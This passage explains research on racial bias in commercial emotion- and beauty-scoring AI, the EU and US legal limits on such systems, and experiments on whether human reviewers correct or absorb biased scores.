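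Her advice about smiling follows from Microsoft's results but not from Face++'s. A broad smile could close the gap between Black and white candidates in Microsoft's contempt scores, but the gap in Face++'s anger scores would remain however broadly a Black candidate smiled.

By 2022 Rhue was asking whether faces need to be analysed this way at all, and calling for a pause and reflection. This goes well beyond the 2018 study, which could show only that two products treated two groups differently. Her later research gives more support for asking the question. *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency* (Rhue, 2024) compared three commercial emotion AIs on two sets of images and found their scores "highly inconsistent", which she took as a reason to doubt emotion AI more generally. If one product rates a face as happy and another rates it as angry,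 at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows what the person felt.

A 2022 press account of Rhue's work names Amazon Rekognition as a third service, but the 2018 study compared only Face++ and Microsoft, and her school's summaries in 2022 and 2025 list the same two. The account most likely describes the later study, which she published in 2024, although its abstract doesn't name the three products.

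### Reception and Microsoft's withdrawal

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Rhue's finding as incident 454. The entry's two reports, *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) and *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test* (2019), are both Rhue's own accounts of the same study, so the entry is not an independent source for the finding.

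*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident as a worked example, with Microsoft as the provider. The paper compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing.

Press accounts have sometimes simplified the result. The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance* describes the software as finding Black players angrier than their white teammates, which matches the results from Face++ but omits those from Microsoft's software.

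In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face software that infer emotions and attributes such as gender and age. The company cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising from faces across regions and groups, and privacy concerns. It still allowed for such features in accessibility tools like Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. The NBC News article that cited Rhue's research was about this decision, but the citation is not evidence that her study influenced Microsoft. The company's stated reasons were also much broader than a racial disparity, and come closer to the objection that fairer scores wouldn't be enough.

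### Legal limits

The European Union's AI Act has banned most emotion AI in workplaces and schools since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It does not cover software that scores the anger in an employee's emails, even though Törnberg's results suggest that such software can have a similar bias.

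The Act also distinguishes expressions from emotions. A program counts as an emotion recognition system if it infers happiness from a smile, but not if it only detects the smile. Face++'s anger score would therefore count as emotion recognition, while its smile score would not. The Act's preamble cites both the doubtful science and the risk of discrimination as reasons for the ban, so a company can't avoid the ban by showing that its scores are equal across races.

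The United States has no comparable national ban. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they plan to use AI to analyse a video interview, explain how it works and get their consent. Consent offers limited protection to someone who needs the job, and an applicant who agrees cannot know whether the software will read their face differently from a white applicant's.

The EU generally permits emotion AI outside workplaces and schools but classes it as high-risk, which means its use requires human oversight. The protection this offers depends on whether the person overseeing the software can recognise a biased score and is willing to overrule it.

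## Whether people correct biased AI scores

A common proposal for dealing with biased AI is to have a person review each score before anyone acts on it. A team including Mike Teodorescu and Gerald Kane, two information systems professors, says any decision process that relies on machine learning needs some human oversight, according to Boston College's *Machine learning systems need informed (i.e., human) oversight* (2021). Members of the European Parliament have asked for human oversight of all workplace decisions, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*. In hiring, software might score a video interview, and a recruiter would review the score before deciding whether to invite the candidate back.

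Rhue has run two experiments on whether reviewers disregard bad scores. Both are about the anchoring effect, the tendency of people's judgments to stay close to a number they have already seen.

### How an anchor can carry bias

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In one of their experiments, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. People seemed to start from the number on the wheel and adjust too little, although it had nothing to do with the question.

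With an AI score, a simple way to picture the effect is a weighted average:

final score = w × AI score + (1 − w) × own judgment,

where w is between 0 and 1. Suppose two candidates have the same expression, and the software gives the white candidate 10 for anger and the Black candidate 30. A recruiter who would have given both of them 10, but who puts a weight of 0.4 on the software, ends up with 10 and 18. She had no bias of her own, and her scores now have a gap of 8 points.

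Rhue also considered an argument by Cowgill and Tucker that the realistic alternative to biased software is a biased person. If the recruiter's own judgments had a gap of 30 points, giving the same weight to the software's scores, with their 20-point gap, would reduce her gap to 26 points. Whether a biased score does harm therefore depends on how people judge without it.

### Miss America and the beauty score

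For *Beauty is in the AI of the Beholder* (2019), Rhue used press pictures of 26 contestants in the 2018 Miss America pageant, the top 15 plus 11 others she added for diversity. All were smiling and had full make-up and similar hairstyles. She classified their skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Face++, one of the two services in her basketball audit, scored each face for beauty from 0 to 100 and estimated the woman's age. Rhue chose beauty as a subjective measure and age as an objective one.

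She then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, to judge the same pictures. For beauty, one group saw no score and another saw the score from Face++. For age, there were two similar groups and a third that saw the estimate together with the software's average error across all the pictures. Rhue could not report an error for beauty because there is no true value to compare the score with. Each picture received five ratings per group, for a total of 130 ratings per group and 650 in all.

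Face++ gave the contestants an average beauty score of 80.1. Raters who didn't see the software's scores gave them an average of 70.5, and those who did gave them 73.9. As expected from anchoring, the average gap between a rater's score and the software's, in either direction, was smaller among raters who saw the software's scores (10.0 points, compared with 13.8).

Rhue's main model lets the effect of the score depend on skin type:

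rating = a + 11.35 × guide − 0.64 × skin − 2.56 × (guide × skin).

Guide is 1 for a rater who saw the software's score and 0 for one who didn't. For any one face, seeing the score therefore changes the rating by

11.35 − 2.56 × skin.

The standard errors of these two numbers are 3.5 and 1.0, and both are statistically significant. Combining the coefficients with the group averages gives a typical score for each skin type:

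| Skin type | Face++ | Raters, no score | Raters, shown the score | Effect of seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lightest) | 84 | 72 | 81 | +8.8 |
| 2 | 82 | 71 | 77 | +6.2 |
| 3 | 80 | 71 | 74 | +3.7 |
| 4 | 78 | 70 | 71 | +1.1 |
| 5 | 77 | 69 | 68 | −1.5 |
| 6 (darkest) | 75 | 69 | 65 | −4.0 |

### Did the bias spread?

Rhue concluded that "bias is contagious" for a subjective measure. Face++ scores favoured lighter skin, and so did raters who saw them. Raters who saw no score showed no significant skin-tone bias.

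The evidence about Face++ is the weakest part of the paper. The product's beauty score fell by 1.75 points for each step towards darker skin, with a standard error of 0.94, so the result was significant only at the 10% level. Twenty-six faces are too few to establish that Face++ generally favours lighter skin. This matters less for the claim about contagion, because the scores the raters saw did fall as skin got darker.

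The finding about the raters who saw no score is also uncertain. Their ratings fell by 0.64 points per step in skin tone, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.2 to +1.0, so they could have been unbiased or as biased as the software. The model's estimate of 2.56 is better evidence because it compares the two groups of raters directly. Something about seeing the scores made the ratings depend more on skin tone.

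It is harder to say that the raters picked up this dependence from Face++. Those who saw the scores marked contestants down by about 3.2 points per step, nearly twice the software's 1.75. If they had taken a weighted average of the software's scores and their own judgments, the drop would lie between the software's and the one in their own judgments. The rise in the average rating from 70.5 to 73.9 implies a weight of about 0.36 on the software, which would have produced a drop of about 1.0 point per step.

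The last row of the table has the same problem. For the darkest skin, raters without guidance gave about 69 and Face++ gave about 75. An anchor of 75 should have pulled ratings up, but they fell to about 65.

Chance may explain some of this. The steeper slope has a standard error of about 0.7, so it is only about two standard errors from the software's slope, and the real uncertainty is probably greater because the same 26 faces appear repeatedly. The average skin type was about 3.1, so the figures for type 6 are at the edge of the data. Raters may also have read the scores as relative marks. When most contestants get about 80, a 75 can look poor, and a rater might exaggerate the difference. That would still be a harmful effect of showing people the scores, but a different one from anchoring.

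### Age, and a warning about errors

Face++ overestimated the contestants' ages by 9.6 years on average, putting them at 31.6. Raters who saw no estimate were off by 8.0 years and those who saw it by 8.95, a difference that could be due to chance. Rhue concluded that the software did not anchor judgments of age, and that bias is therefore a more serious concern for subjective measures.

Her own averages cast doubt on the first part. Raters' guesses were an average of 6.3 years from the software's estimate when they didn't see it and 3.9 years when they did, with standard errors of about 0.4 in each group. That is a proportionally larger change than the one for beauty. The regression that found no anchoring seems to have used the signed difference, in which guesses above and below the software's cancel out. Its coefficient of −0.61 equals the change in the average signed difference, from 1.47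 to 0.86. If two raters guess 25 and 37 for a woman whom Face++ puts at 31, their average signed difference is zero. If they see its estimate and guess 30 and 32, the average is still zero, although both guesses are five years closer.

This weakens the contrast between subjective and objective measures, which Rhue presented as a main contribution of the paper. It doesn't show that any skin-tone bias spread in the age judgments, and the model's results gave no sign that it did.

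Rhue used the third age group to test information transparency, which in her experiments means telling people about an AI system's errors or unfairness before they judge. She had some reason to expect it to work. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people followed a robot's poor guidance in an emergency, but trusted it less when there were signs that it was broken.

On average, reporting the error reduced raters' own errors by only 0.27 years, with a standard error of 0.67. A fuller model gives

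change in a rater's error = −2.43 + 0.22 × the software's error.

When Face++ misjudged a face's age by two years, the warning made raters about two years more accurate. When it was off by 20 years, the warning made them about two years less accurate, and the switch from helping to hurting came at an error of about 11 years. The warning therefore helped most when the software was nearly right, whereas a safeguard needs to help most when the software is badly wrong. Raters can't tell from an average error which faces the software got wrong. The paper's abstract states that the information reduced raters' errors, but the more cautious discussion section states that it "does not necessarily increase participants' accuracy".

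### Anchoring or trust?

People may also move towards an AI score because they think it is informative. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins raises this objection to another experiment on AI and anchoring. The researcher can observe only whether a person disagrees with the AI, so someone who starts from its answer and adjusts too little will look the same as someone who defers to it unless they see a clear reason not to.

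The objection also applies to Rhue's beauty experiment, and it affects the choice of remedy. Accurate information about the software's faults should help if people defer because they overestimate the software. But if just seeing its score shifts their judgment, they may need to record their own score first.

### Telling people that the software is unfair

Rhue tested the first remedy on emotion AI in a paper that *Information Systems Research* published online in 2023 and in print in September 2024. Human labellers identified emotions in the same two sets of images that the three commercial products had scored. Rhue also gave the labellers the products' scores and measures of how fair the scoring was.

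Rhue judged the results using what she calls inference inconsistencies, which are mismatches between a facial expression and its emotion label, such as a smiling face labeled "angry." This measure does not require knowing what the person in the picture felt.

The warning would correct a disparity only if the labellers anchored selectively. In the earlier example, the software gives a white candidate 10 for anger and a Black candidate 30 for the same expression. A recruiter who hears that the software is unfair might distrust it in general and lower the weight she gives its scores from 0.4 to 0.2. The gap between her ratings of the two candidates then falls from 8 points to 4, but she also relies less on the scores that were right. To close the gap while still using the software, she has to keep relying on the white candidate's score and discard the Black candidate's.

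People would find it hard to correct biased scores because a fairness measure describes a group, and a labeller looking at one face does not know whether its score is biased. A recruiter could also face a legal problem, since the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race.

Rhue found no evidence of selective anchoring. Labellers who knew about the unfairness could still rely on the scores and repeat the scores' inconsistencies. The effect of the information varied by emotion, and some evidence suggested that it increased the labellers' own inconsistencies. According to the plain-language summary in *Information Systems Research*'s *Research Spotlights* (2024), emotion AI needs "careful policies".

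People anchored less on the AI's scores when the emotion was easier to recognise. Rhue notes that humans evolved to recognise emotions, especially happiness, so they may need less help with a broad smile. But in her basketball audit, the racial gap in Microsoft's contempt scores appeared when expressions were ambiguous, which is when a reviewer is likely to rely on the software most.

The disagreement among the three products also complicates human review. If reviewers stay close to whatever score they see, a candidate's final rating will depend partly on which product the employer bought. An employer could run two products and ignore both scores when they differ widely, but if that happened often, the employer would have little reason to pay for either product.

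### Other tests of human review

Experiments on hiring mostly support Rhue's pessimism. *BiasLab* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a race-biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. This shows bias spreading from software to people more clearly than the beauty scores do.

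Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested professionals, who might be expected to do better than online raters. In their experiment, 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased.

People would have agreed with some of the AI's advice anyway, so a rate of 55% does not mean that the AI determined 55% of the decisions. If each decision were a choice between two equally good candidates, someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it half the time. More importantly, the rate did not drop when the AI discriminated. The fair version of the AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), but people's own biases still influenced them.

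Explanations may not help much either. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also gives examples of successful oversight, such as child welfare experts in the UK correcting an algorithm's erroneous advice and millions of people spotting factual mistakes by ChatGPT. However, users can rarely check an anger score the way they can check a fact.

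The best evidence for human review comes from Denmark. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people. Before they start, a recommender system offers them a list of candidates, which they can use or skip. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI, by a measure of gender fairness that takes qualifications into account. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates themselves.

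Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on a job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed in ways that affect the result. Kaya also works for Jobindex. Still, the study covers real decisions on a large scale and is a serious counterexample to the view that human review can only pass on an AI's bias.

The recruiters' task may explain much of the difference. Rhue's labellers reacted to a number attached to a face, while the Danish recruiters had to find further candidates themselves. Jobindex also hid every candidate's name, photograph, date of birth and gender from the recruiters. Kaya and Bogers found that more deliberation was associated with fairer results. Companies that buy software to save time tend to lose that deliberation, and Kaya and Bogers cite research by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters "fell asleep at the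 wheel" when they had better AI.

### Rhue's view of human intervention

In a 2022 interview with The Baltimore Sun, Rhue said that every situation needs both AI tools and human intervention to mitigate bias (reprinted in The Star as *US professor wants to expose the hidden bias in AI*, 2022). Three years earlier, she had written that her beauty experiment "weakens the suggestion of human intervention" as a remedy.

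The two statements are compatible if the human does something other than approve scores one at a time. In the 2019 paper, Rhue asked organisations to reduce the bias in the software itself and not rely solely on human oversight. She also advised them to be careful about using AI to assess subjective qualities such as "cultural fit", where nobody can give employees an error rate. Her later paper is about the limits of correcting bias through individual decisions.

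Her 2022 remark is still too optimistic if she meant that adding a reviewer makes a biased score safe to use. A manager can intervene more effectively by refusing to buy the product or by comparing a year of its scores across racial groups. That comparison would reveal a disparity that a recruiter looking at one candidate would almost certainly miss.
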